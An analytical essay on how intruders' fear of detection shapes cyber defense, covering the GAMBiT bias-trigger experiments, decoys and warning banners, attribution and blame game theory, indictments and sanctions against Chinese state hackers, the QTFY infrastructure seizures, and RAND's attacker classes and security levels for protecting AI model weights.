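If intruders have predictable fears, a defender might be able to steer them. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, is funding work on this through its ReSCIND program, which it planned as a 45-month effort from about November 2023 (*ReSCIND BAA*). One ReSCIND project, GAMBiT, recruited skilled hackers to attack a simulated company of about 40 machines for two eight-hour days. Some participants met "triggers", baits that exploit common errors of judgment (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*).

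One bait targeted loss aversion, which in prospect theory is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Participants found a file of notes, apparently left by an earlier attacker, that mentioned login details for a valuable account and a second way in. Using the login details would be quick, but less certain to work and more likely to attract attention. The designers expected participants to take this quick route because the slower, more reliable one would feel like losing time.

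*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 61 participants, 41 with triggers and 20 without. In the final two rounds, participants with triggers aimed 49.5% of their commands at machines that led toward the goal, compared with 67.8% for those without. Participants with triggers also made less progress through the network and set off more security alerts. The shortcut seemed to have an especially large effect.

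These results are promising but tentative, because the groups took part months apart, most participants did not get past the second of twelve stages, and the difference in progress only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0495). The shortcut may also work worst on the attackers who most fear detection. Someone with sixteen hours and no risk of prison has more reason to worry about time than about alarms, but an intelligence officer with two years would probably take the slow route.

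The project's researchers don't agree on what a loss-averse intruder would do. In *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025) assume that he works harder to keep his access. They had an AI model read the notes of 17 participants and count the steps each took to stay in the network, such as altering accounts, which averaged about 14. Participants who described themselves as less willing to take risks took more of these steps, although the statistical model as a whole was not significant. In their software for inferring biases, Beltz and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that a loss-averse intruder avoids such steps because each one could give him away.

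Both assumptions are reasonable because the intruder can lose either his access or his anonymity. A second back door protects his access but gives defenders one more thing to find. An intruder will plant several if he mainly fears being locked out, but few if he mainly fears being identified. So knowing that an intruder hates losses helps a defender very little unless the defender also knows which loss the intruder fears more.

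Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, analyzed network alerts from 33 participants. Relative to scouting, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a risk-taking questionnaire did about three times as much breaking in and data collection. They found no significant effect of the triggers on the techniques participants used, which is another reason to be cautious about the GAMBiT results. With so few participants and so many comparisons, the individual links are only tentative.

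Ambiguity aversion, a related idea, is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Intruders with the same preference might avoid a network whose monitoring they know nothing about, which would give companies a reason to keep their defenses secret. Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, tried to infer this trait from the behavior of 29 GAMBiT participants. Their model gave it an average probability of 0.21, against 0.44 for loss aversion in an existing model, but neither model had been properly calibrated, so the comparison doesn't mean much. Carney and colleagues suspect that the setup affected the result, because participants faced no penalty comparable to "getting caught". They propose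 a new experiment that removes participants from the network when an uncertain attack fails.

### What can testers tell us about real attackers?

Professional testers have the skills of real attackers, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues call them the closest group available for such research. But their clients have given them permission, so a tester who sets off every alarm still gets paid and isn't arrested. Testers in the Tularosa study also had far less time than usual; over half said a typical job lasts a week or more.

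Testers are therefore more like a ransomware crew than a spy service in what they could lose. Their experience is fairly good evidence that decoys waste time and set off alarms even when the attacker isn't afraid. But it is weak evidence of what a frightened attacker would do. He might leave at the first sign of a decoy, or scan so little that he never touches one. Questionnaires can measure a tester's general risk tolerance, but during the experiment he hardly cares whether the attack is traced to him.

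*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014) reports two field experiments in which researchers at an American university set up computers, 86 in one and 502 in the other, for strangers to break into. When intruders guessed their way in, some of the machines displayed a warning that the system was under surveillance. Some versions of the warning added that the evidence might go to the police. The warning didn't make intruders leave at once or come back less often, but it did shorten their visits.

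A later trial recorded 2,942 intrusions on 660 computers and found that the warning had no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands or returned. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that grades crime-prevention programs, rates the banners "Ineffective". But *David Maimon*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of one of the researchers, cites a study as showing a significant effect on how intruders moved around the system, while CrimeSolutions reports no such effect from the same study.

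These intruders were breaking the law, but a banner on a university computer probably didn't convince many of them that the police would pursue them. Some may have been automated programs that couldn't read it. Like the testers, they had little to lose, so their behavior doesn't show how a spy service would react.

### Quieter intruders

Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when an offender keeps offending but changes his methods to avoid being caught. The shorter visits under the warning banner may be a small example. State hackers make much larger adjustments. *Chinese State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes hackers who route their traffic through rented servers and through devices in homes and small offices to evade detection.

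A spy can steal more by copying files more slowly. Suppose he copies 10 files a week and has a 10% chance each week of being discovered. He will last 10 weeks on average and get about 100 files. If he copies 2.5 files a week and that cuts his weekly risk to 2%, he will last 50 weeks on average and get about 125. If the risk falls only in proportion to the copying, to 2.5%, he gets the same 100 files but takes four times as long. Monitoring that reacts mainly to large transfers could therefore leave a patient spy better off. Such monitoring still helps if the files lose value over time or if threat hunters have a good chance of finding him however little he copies.

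A slower attack isn't always harder to detect. In *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem*, Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis (2021) ran real malicious software on a small network with a camera and an infected router, and trained programs to detect it. When they slowed a keylogger, which records what people type, from sending data ten times a second to once every two seconds, one detector still caught it 99.7% of the time. That result comes from a single detector on a tiny network, where there was little ordinary traffic to hide in.

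### Weaker targets and bolder attackers

The same study simulated how attitudes to risk affect the choice of weapon. The attacker picks either the keylogger or ransomware, which is worth more but which the detectors catch more often. His expected payoff is (1 − p) × u(v), where p is the chance of detection and u(v) is how much he values a prize of size v:

u(v) = (1 − e^(−αv)) / α

An attacker with a positive α dislikes risk, because each extra unit of loot adds less satisfaction than the last, while one with a negative α likes risk. Given the same detection rates, a risk-neutral attacker would switch from the keylogger to ransomware once ransomware was worth about 23 times as much. That threshold rises to 64 times when α is 0.04 and falls to about 16 times when α is −0.04.

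Galinkin and colleagues suggest that cautious attackers may therefore look for less well-guarded targets, while bold ones will be less influenced by a defender's strategy. That is plausible, but the simulation gave attackers no other targets. It also left out punishment; a detected attacker simply got nothing. The detectors caught the default keylogger about 94% of the time on average, so a penalty of only 7% of the loot would have deterred a risk-neutral attacker from using it.

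A defense that sends attackers to a weaker target protects one company at another's expense. Switching targets is easy for a criminal who will take anyone's money, but harder for a spy who wants one particular ministry's mail. The spy can still look for a weaker route to the same target through a supplier, as the SolarWinds hackers did.

Better monitoring can also change the mix of attackers who still break in. If ten cautious groups and ten bold ones break into a company each year, and only the cautious ones leave when an alarm sounds, the company will see alarms end half of its intrusions. Suppose it then buys better monitoring, and eight of the cautious groups stay away. Intrusions fall from twenty to twelve, but only two of the twelve intruders, or about 17%, will now leave when they hear the alarm. If the company had been relying on alarms to end intrusions, it will need people who can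 remove the other intruders.

A drop in detected intrusions is hard to interpret because the attackers may have stayed away, targeted a supplier instead, or become better at hiding. A company could hire testers to try the quieter methods, which would at least show whether its monitoring can catch them.

### Throw the intruder out, or watch?

Once defenders find an intruder, they can remove him immediately or watch him while they work out how he got in. Watching helps only if he doesn't know about it, so defenders are choosing how much to let him learn.

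In August 2025 the NSA and partner agencies published *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (IC3, 2025), an advisory on Chinese state hackers that covers the campaign often known as Salt Typhoon. The advisory explains that these hackers often modify routers to keep long-term access, and it tells organizations to fully understand the hackers' access before taking any visible action. If a spy has five ways in and loses one, he knows that somebody has noticed him and can hide the other four. He may also fight to stay, as the SVR's hackers did at the State Department in 2014.

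Waiting can reduce the expected loss, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a spy steals 2 units of information a week. If the defenders act today, they have a 60% chance of missing a back door, which would let him continue unnoticed for another 30 weeks. The expected loss is 0.6 × 60, or 36 units. If they watch for three weeks first, they lose 6 units but cut the chance of missing a back door to 20%, so the expected loss is 6 + 0.2 × 60, or 18 units, half as much.

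Now suppose the intruder belongs to a ransomware crew that has a 20% chance each day of encrypting everything, for a loss of 100. If the defenders watch for two days, the chance of encryption is 36%, and over three weeks it is almost certain. They should cut the crew off immediately, even if they might miss a back door, because an incomplete eviction still gives them time to protect the backups. They should also act immediately against a thief like Bybit's, who needs only one transfer, and against a spy who is about to copy something that matters more than the rest of the network. Defenders usually have little reason to wait with hacktivists either, since hacktivists will announce themselves anyway.

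The early stages of an intrusion can look much the same whether the intruder is a spy or a ransomware crew. Defenders who can't tell which they face could first quietly disconnect the backups and restrict access to their most important systems and data, then watch. A careful spy may notice those changes, but alerting a spy is usually a smaller mistake than watching a ransomware crew for a week.

### Which defense for which attacker?

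The ratings below draw on both the experiments and the payoff reasoning. The ratings for the cautious spy rest mostly on the payoff reasoning, because nobody in the experiments had as much to lose.

| Defense | Spy service that fears discovery | Ransomware crew or state thief with little to lose | Hacktivist who wants credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Strong: they cut into a margin that the risk of discovery has already thinned | Strong: without access there is no money | Strong: many quit when easy targets run out |
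| Live monitoring | Very strong: it stops the theft and burns the tools | Strong, if someone acts before the encryption or transfer | Moderate: it limits damage, but a failed attack can still bring publicity |
| Decoys | Probably strong: they give early alarms and may scare it off | Moderate: they waste time, and their alarms help if someone responds | Weak against traffic floods, which never enter the network |
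| Logs and threat hunting | Strong: late discovery still ends access and burns tools | Weak: the victim will find out anyway | Weak: discovery is part of the plan |
| Shared signatures | Strong: one discovery can expose other operations | Limited: cheap tools are easy to repackage | Weak: common tools cost little to replace |
| Warning banners | Probably weak: it already expects surveillance | Weak: real intruders left sooner but came back as often | Weak: a banner adds little to the risk of arrest |
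| Watching before eviction | Often worthwhile: it helps defenders find every way in | Dangerous: the main damage can happen within hours | Rarely worthwhile: there is little more to learn |

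## Do public blame, indictments and sanctions change what state hackers do?

Governments can sometimes arrest an intruder, freeze his employer's money or seize the servers he hides behind. A company can't do any of these, though it can throw him out of its network. Some government measures raise the penalty for being identified (P in the payoff formula), and others raise the value of burned tools, servers and access (B).

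| Measure | Main cost to a state hacking service | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Public attribution | Diplomatic standing, and a higher risk of retaliation | P |
| Indictment | The named hackers' travel and careers | P |
| Sanctions | Money and foreign business of the people and companies listed | P |
| Publishing tools and server addresses | Tools that other victims can now recognize | B |
| Seizing infrastructure | A whole server network at once | B |

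A government has to work out who was responsible before it can blame, charge or sanction anyone. Publishing an intruder's tools hurts him even if nobody has identified him, as happened with MiniDuke and Icefog.

Indictments and sanctions can also hurt the people who carry out an operation more than those who order it. An indictment may keep a lieutenant from ever vacationing in Europe, while the general who gave him the order travels freely. Sanctions can ruin a contractor's foreign business without hurting its government client, if the client can hire another contractor.

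### 93 defendants and a handful of arrests

The United States first charged foreign officials with hacking in May 2014, when it indicted five officers of China's Unit 61398. In *Persistent Enforcement*, Hinck and Maurer (2020) found 24 such cases over the next six years, including a few about online influence campaigns. Seven concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. Of the 93 people charged, police had arrested only 6%.

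Like ransomware hackers in Russia, indicted state hackers can't safely travel to countries that cooperate with American police. The spy service they work for may also stop using them because their identities are public. Hinck and Maurer suggest these risks could discourage freelancers from working for spy services, though they don't measure whether they have.

Publishing names can also expose people whom nobody has charged. In October 2018 the United States indicted seven GRU officers, including members of the team that the Dutch had caught outside the chemical weapons organization in The Hague. Bellingcat, a research group that works from public records, used the published names to find a vehicle registration list that pointed to 305 possible GRU operatives. That exposure may hurt an intelligence service more than limits on where seven officers can travel.

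Charges take a long time because prosecutors need evidence they can show in court without revealing secret sources. The GRU broke into the Democratic National Committee in the spring of 2016, but the indictment came in the summer of 2018, long after the election. Charges can also lead other countries to respond in kind. Russia has sanctioned U.S. Justice Department officials over one hacker's extradition, and former NSA hackers have worried that China or Russia might try to arrest them.

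Hinck and Maurer conclude that criminal charges don't appear to hurt states enough to make them stop hacking. They think charges may instead force hackers to put more effort into hiding. Each operation would then take more resources, but the hackers who made the effort would also be harder for their next victims to detect.

### How better attribution can backfire

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that a country that gets better at identifying its attackers won't always suffer fewer attacks. The paper models one potential victim and one or more potential attackers. The victim's evidence is imperfect, so it may miss an attack, blame the wrong country or detect an attack that never happened. It gains by retaliating against a guilty country and loses by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough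 of guilt. The attackers know how good the victim's evidence is.

In one example, the United States is the victim and North Korea is the only potential attacker. North Korea gains 1/3 by attacking and loses 1 if the United States retaliates. The United States will retaliate only if an alarm is at least as likely to be real as false. An alarm goes off 75% of the time when North Korea attacks and 25% of the time when it doesn't.

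Suppose North Korea gets 48 chances to attack and takes 12 of them. Nine of the attacks set off alarms, and there are nine false alarms on the other 36 occasions. An alarm is then as likely to be real as false, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of them. An attack raises the chance of an alarm from 1/4 to 3/4, so it raises the chance of retaliation from 1/6 to 1/2, which cancels out North Korea's gain from attacking. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior. If North Korea attacked more often, most alarms would be real, the United States would retaliate after every alarm, and attacking would no longer benefit North Korea.

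Now the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, and finds it in a third of the attacks it detects. Of the 12 attacks, three now come with proof and six set off an ordinary alarm without the snippet. There are still nine false alarms, so an ordinary alarm has only a 40% chance of being real, and the United States stops retaliating after ordinary alarms. North Korea then faces retaliation for only the quarter of its attacks where the snippet turns up, which isn't enough to outweigh a gain of 1/3. It attacks more often, until it attacks on 16 of its 48 chances. Eight ordinary alarms are then real and eight are false, so the United States is again willing to retaliate after some of them.

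The United States has strictly better evidence than before but suffers a third more attacks, because the snippet made every alarm without it look more innocent.

A second example shows how one aggressive attacker makes it easier for another to hide. Iran is the victim, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi attacks it detects. Israel takes four fifths of its chances to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half, so an Israeli-looking attack is 76% likely to be Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

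Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. The rest follows in steps:

1. If both countries kept attacking at the old rate, a Saudi-looking attack would have only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after one.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every chance.
3. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence in an Israeli-looking attack falls from 76% to 62%, and it stops retaliating after those as well.
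4. Israel also attacks at every chance.

Iran misses fewer attacks than before but deters nobody. In general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts toward it and away from the others, who then attack more. A country that threatens only its worst enemies may therefore encourage everyone else to attack. Baliga and colleagues also find that aggressive countries are the most attractive to imitate, which fits the GRU's decision to forge clues pointing to North Korea at the 2018 Olympics.

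Mistaken suspicion of this kind has nearly caused trouble. In 1998, while preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the United States traced break-ins at military computers to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose culprit is clear always strengthen deterrence. Adding a more destructive means of retaliation also helps, but adding a milder one can weaken deterrence, because a victim unsure who attacked it will choose the milder response over the harsher one it would otherwise have used. An indictment might have that effect if it replaces serious sanctions, but not if the victim would otherwise have done nothing.

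Baliga and colleagues chose the figures in both examples to show that these effects are possible. Real attackers may not know their victim's evidence well enough to respond this way. The model also treats attribution as useful only for retaliation, but knowing who is in the network helps defenders in other ways, such as working out which back doors to look for.

### When a victim does better to stay silent

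A victim that knows who attacked it must still decide whether to tell anyone. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models that choice as a "blame game" in which the attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it. A country that fears losing a trade agreement is vulnerable, while one already under heavy sanctions may not be.

Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain, g. Blaming an invulnerable one has a cost, C, because the victim looks weak when it can't follow up, or because the attacker strikes back. Silence has a cost too, n, such as public anger that the government did nothing. If the victim thinks there is a chance v that the attacker is vulnerable, it can expect v × g − (1 − v) × C from blaming and −n from silence. It should therefore blame the attacker when

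v > (C − n) / (g + C)

With g = 4, C = 6 and n = 1, the victim should accuse the attacker only if it thinks the attacker is more than 50% likely to be vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 4, the threshold drops to 20%. A government may thus accuse another country mainly because its own voters demand it. On Edwards and colleagues' reading, growing public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for the 2016 election hacks, even though President Obama said he doubted that shaming would work.

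A victim that is certain the attacker is invulnerable should accuse it publicly only if staying silent would hurt the victim more than making an empty accusation. Syria at first neither acknowledged Israel's 2007 raid nor blamed Israel for it. It had no good way to retaliate, and an accusation would have drawn attention to that.

In this game, an invulnerable attacker always attacks. A vulnerable attacker that expects to be blamed attacks only if it would gain more from the attack than it would lose from the blame. Edwards and colleagues conclude that better attribution alone rarely helps the victim, and that the way to deter an attacker is to reduce its gain or increase its loss.

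The game leaves out how an accusation against an invulnerable attacker can still help other targets protect themselves or persuade an ally to act. Suppose the victim loses 1 by staying silent and 3 by making an empty accusation. It stays silent in the original game, but it should speak if it values the help to others at more than 2. A victim that cares only about itself will therefore speak too rarely. A government can also provide some of this help by publishing the hackers' tools without naming their country.

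### Did China stop stealing trade secrets?

The best-known test of public pressure is the American response to China's theft of business secrets from American companies. Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 in February 2013, and the indictment followed in May 2014. In April 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions against people behind serious cyber attacks, and by that August his government was preparing to use them on Chinese companies and individuals. On September 25, 2015, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage.

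In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, counted 262 break-ins by 72 suspected China-based groups from early 2013 to mid-2016. Of these, 182 hit American organizations' networks and 80 hit networks in 25 other countries. Active break-ins dropped from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), American security executives and government advisers said China seemed to be keeping its promise.

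The agreement can't have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier. The indictment is a more likely cause, because the decline began at about the time prosecutors announced it. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder, told Reuters that he credited the indictment and the embarrassment caused by his company's 2013 report, though he had an obvious interest in crediting the report. According to the same story, the drop was steepest in the summer of 2015, when China faced the threat of sanctions just before Xi's state visit. The Cipher Brief reports that China also arrested a number of hackers from a list the US government had supplied. FireEye suspects that some of the summer's lull was meant to avoid bad publicity during the visit.

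Xi was also changing China's military for his own reasons. His anti-corruption drive, which began soon after he took power in late 2012, went after officials who used state resources for private ends. Army hackers who stole secrets for companies on the side would have been likely targets. He also centralized the country's hacking forces in a new branch of the military on December 31, 2015. That was too late to explain a decline that began in mid-2014, although officers who expected a reorganization may have cut back earlier.

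Some of the decline may only reflect what FireEye could see, since it relied largely on its own customers' networks. Spies often go unnoticed for months, so a count made in June 2016 would have missed some break-ins from that spring. Some hackers were also adapting. After a report exposed one group's favorite tool in late 2014, the group built replacements, some designed to avoid detection. Another group seems to have stopped attacking American organizations but broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan, and it kept taking over American servers, presumably for use in those attacks. A third group, which targeted chemical companies, kept the same tools and servers for two years.

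Comparing countries could help show which explanation is right. Hinck and Maurer knew of no American ally that had brought charges of this kind by 2020. If the indictment caused the decline, break-ins should have fallen more in the United States than elsewhere, whereas a reorganization in Beijing should have reduced them everywhere. FireEye's monthly chart combines all the countries, so it can't be used to make this comparison.

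It is also hard to tell whether China kept the agreement, because the agreement banned only theft for commercial advantage. FireEye often saw groups take files that both an army and a company could use, such as files on navigation technology. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, compared with 60 to 70 active groups in 2013.

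The restraint didn't last. Hinck and Maurer date the agreement's breakdown to late 2018, when the United States announced further charges of economic espionage. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to protect. But China had also recently reorganized its hacking force, which would have been ready to resume work.

American pressure probably contributed to the decline. The steep drop in 2015 came when China had something specific to lose on a known date and was, in the blame game's terms, temporarily vulnerable. But it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the total decline the pressure explains, so attributing the 90% drop to an indictment or an agreement is claiming too much.

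### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon carry on

Two more recent Chinese groups have kept operating after heavy exposure. Volt Typhoon breaks into American power, water and transport systems, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. Microsoft and several governments publicly described the group in May 2023. That December, the US government disrupted the KV botnet, a network of hijacked devices that the group used to disguise its traffic. Uren (2026) reports in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that a sister network called JDY has more than doubled in size since then.

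Exposure may have served one of Volt Typhoon's purposes. A threat to turn off a country's electricity can deter it from entering a war only if its leaders know about the threat. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly admitted the attacks at a meeting in Geneva, and that the American side took this as a warning about Taiwan. But the group hid carefully, which suggests it preferred to keep its access secret, because defenders can remove an intruder they know about.

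The hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies, and its intrusions in the United States became public in the fall of 2024. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company for its part in them. A month later, hackers probably from the same group broke into devices at a Canadian telecoms company, according to Canada's cybersecurity agency.

The group's clients also have other suppliers. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Unit 0718 of the Ministry of State Security did business with a company associated with Salt Typhoon. As of June 2026, the unit also had a business relationship with Nanjing Xinjiuwei, the company behind the hacking group QTFY. The advisory doesn't say when either relationship began, so the unit may not have switched from one to the other. But a ministry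 with several contractors can keep spying after losing one to sanctions.

### Seizing QScan and QTRouter

QTFY built QTRouter, the shared relay network that its clients lost in August 2026. On August 26 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the domains of QTRouter and of QScan, the group's scanning platform. QTFY's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate.

QScan searched the internet for weaknesses. It sent tasks to rented servers, mostly outside China, and had a library of more than 200 programs for testing known flaws. On a single day in 2024 it handled more than two million tasks. It also found poorly protected home routers and cameras, which the group hijacked. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through them, so an attack from China could appear to come from an ordinary home near the victim.

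Both platforms had their control domains written into their code. Once the FBI controlled those domains, the machines could no longer receive tasks or log in, and both platforms stopped working (Greig, 2026, *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*). The group had moved QScan to a new domain in December 2025, so it knew how to move a platform, but this is presumably much harder once someone else controls the old domain.

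The FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force published the group's server addresses and file signatures the same day. Both measures can work even if the hackers don't fear punishment. The seizure immediately took away QTFY's network, and the publication makes it risky for the group to reuse whatever survived.

Earlier exposure had not slowed the group down. A QTFY email account received complaints from an American organization with national security duties in November 2019 and from a health care organization in August 2020. The second complaint said that "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong." The group continued for six more years. In May 2024 it took data from more than 300 organizations, and in June 2026 it scanned an American election system but failed to get in.

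American investigators had been following QTFY's infrastructure since 2018. They may have learned a lot about QTFY's clients, but its targets during that time included federal agencies and hospitals.

According to Uren, this was the third Chinese espionage network that the United States had disrupted since December 2023. Another, Raptor Train, ran from May 2020 until September 2024. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* says that it included more than 200,000 devices and that the hackers tried but failed to stop the FBI. Uren describes a cycle in which the United States finds and disrupts a network and China rebuilds it.

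The faster such a cycle repeats, the more it hurts the hackers. In an invented example, a network works for four years and takes four months to replace, so the hackers are without it about 8% of the time. If the government seized each network after one year, they would be without one 25% of the time and would have to build four times as many replacements for the same amount of working time. A service with several networks could switch to another, but the example suggests that finding networks sooner would do more good than a more impressive seizure every few years.

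The FBI can also make a network of hijacked devices harder to rebuild by securing the devices so that they are harder to retake. In 2026 it ran Operation Masquerade against a GRU network of hijacked routers, which the Justice Department describes as a court-approved effort to secure those routers across the United States.

### Is the victim too cautious?

Perhaps punishment fails because victims rarely punish severely. Kaminska (2021), in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, argues that the United States weakens its threats because it is averse to risk. Its leaders fear blaming the wrong country, starting a conflict they can't control or releasing a cyber weapon that spreads to bystanders. The country also depends heavily on poorly secured computers, so it has a lot to lose from retaliation.

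Her main example is NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The White House promised "international consequences". The United States then sanctioned five Russian organizations and 19 people, but those sanctions also covered election interference and other hacks, and many of those listed were already under sanctions or indictment. Britain did even less after WannaCry, an attack the same year that forced its health service to cancel about 20,000 appointments and operations. The British government's only publicly known response was a condemnation.

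American officials have admitted that their responses were weak. The official who oversaw sanctions policy under Obama called the penalties for Russia's 2016 election interference inadequate and said the government knew it at the time. The head of US Cyber Command told senators in 2018 that Russia's president had faced few consequences and would keep interfering.

Such restraint may have causes other than caution. In both models described above, a victim that cares only about average results will sometimes do nothing, because its evidence is too uncertain or because the attacker has nothing to lose. Showing that risk aversion caused the restraint would require cases in which the government was sure of the culprit, had an effective punishment available and still held back. The election case comes closest, since officials thought a stronger response was possible.

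Kaminska's argument is also limited to attacks that disrupt, destroy or influence. She deliberately leaves out espionage, which is most of what China's hackers do. The United States has another reason to be lenient about espionage, because it spies too and doesn't want to create a rule it would break itself.

Baliga and colleagues suggest that a cautious government could make its threats more believable by committing in advance to retaliate after certain kinds of evidence. It should direct this commitment at the attackers most likely to respond to it, who aren't necessarily the most aggressive. Sometimes it should commit to retaliating less often when the evidence is ambiguous, which would also suit leaders who are afraid of making a mistake.

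Defenders of public naming reply that it has purposes besides deterrence. According to Hinck and Maurer, detailed charges help security companies recognize the same hackers elsewhere and can convince outside experts who distrust an accusation made without details. They also give allies a basis for acting together. When the United States charged the seven GRU officers in October 2018, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada blamed the GRU for the same campaign. *Attribution by Indictment* adds the longer-term purpose of defining what states may do to each other's computers. The 2014 charges, for example, distinguished stealing a steel company's secrets from spying on a government.

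Public blame can give hacked companies a benefit they don't deserve. Hinck and Maurer point out that a company can often avoid hard questions about its own security by blaming a foreign state for a break-in.

Publishing hackers' server addresses helps defenders even if it deters no one, but governments rarely measure how much. The agencies that published QTFY's addresses could ask organizations how many intruders they found with the list and how soon it went out of date as the group moved to new servers.

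## Can a single scale of attackers record willingness to be caught?

A late alarm or an indictment can stop one attacker but have no effect on another who is equally skilled. Yet the RAND scale that AI companies usually plan with ranks attackers only by resources and skill. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to the theft of the techniques and know-how used to build AI models.

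### Five classes and five levels

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting advantages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have less of everything except access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
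| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical operations, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

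The classes describe operations rather than the organizations that run them. A skilled group counts as OC2 when it makes a low-priority attempt, and one intelligence service can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. By definition, each class includes the capabilities of every class below it, so a 100-person service can do anything a ten-person gang can.

| Level | Goal | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
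| SL1 | Likely thwarts amateur attempts | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Likely thwarts most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Likely thwarts crime syndicates or insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, decoys, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Likely thwarts most standard operations by leading institutions | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
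| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, protection for key staff |

The levels are cumulative too, so a company at SL4 also has every measure from SL1 to SL3 in place. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

None of the class definitions mentions what an attacker would lose by being caught. The closest is "legal cover", which lowers the penalty for being identified, but RAND lists it as one of the state resources available to OC4 and OC5. A ransomware gang in Russia has similar protection as long as it doesn't attack Russians, though the definition of OC3 doesn't mention this.

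### Where willingness enters the scores

RAND considers willingness when deciding which protections belong at which level. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights or getting closer to them, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. Experts helped score how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. It combines the chance that the target has the weakness, the chance that the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker's willingness to carry out the operation, given its cost and risk, when the theft requires doing so.

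Once a single score combines an attacker's ability and willingness, readers can't recover either one from it. Suppose one expert thinks an intelligence service could easily kidnap a company's engineer but almost never would. Another thinks the service would gladly try but would probably fail. Both give a score of 2. If the first expert is right, a credible threat of retaliation might keep the service away. If the second is right, the company should keep its bodyguards good enough to stop an attempt.

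RAND generally places a countermeasure at the lowest level whose matching class scores above 1 for the attack. If an attack scores 1 for OC4 only because services are reluctant to try it, the countermeasure moves up to SL5, just as it would if they couldn't carry it out. But reluctance can disappear much faster than inability. In a crisis, a government might accept within days a risk it had refused for years, but RAND expects some higher-level protections to take years to build.

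The scores also describe the actor in each class who is most capable of the attack. That keeps planners from underestimating a mixed class like OC3, which contains hackers, terrorists and angry employees. But the most skilled member of a class may not be the boldest, and RAND doesn't explain which of the two the score should then describe.

Boldness matters again when attackers can try more than once. RAND notes that an attacker is more likely to succeed with many attempts than with one. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a cautious service that gives up after its first failure has a 5% chance, while a gang that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

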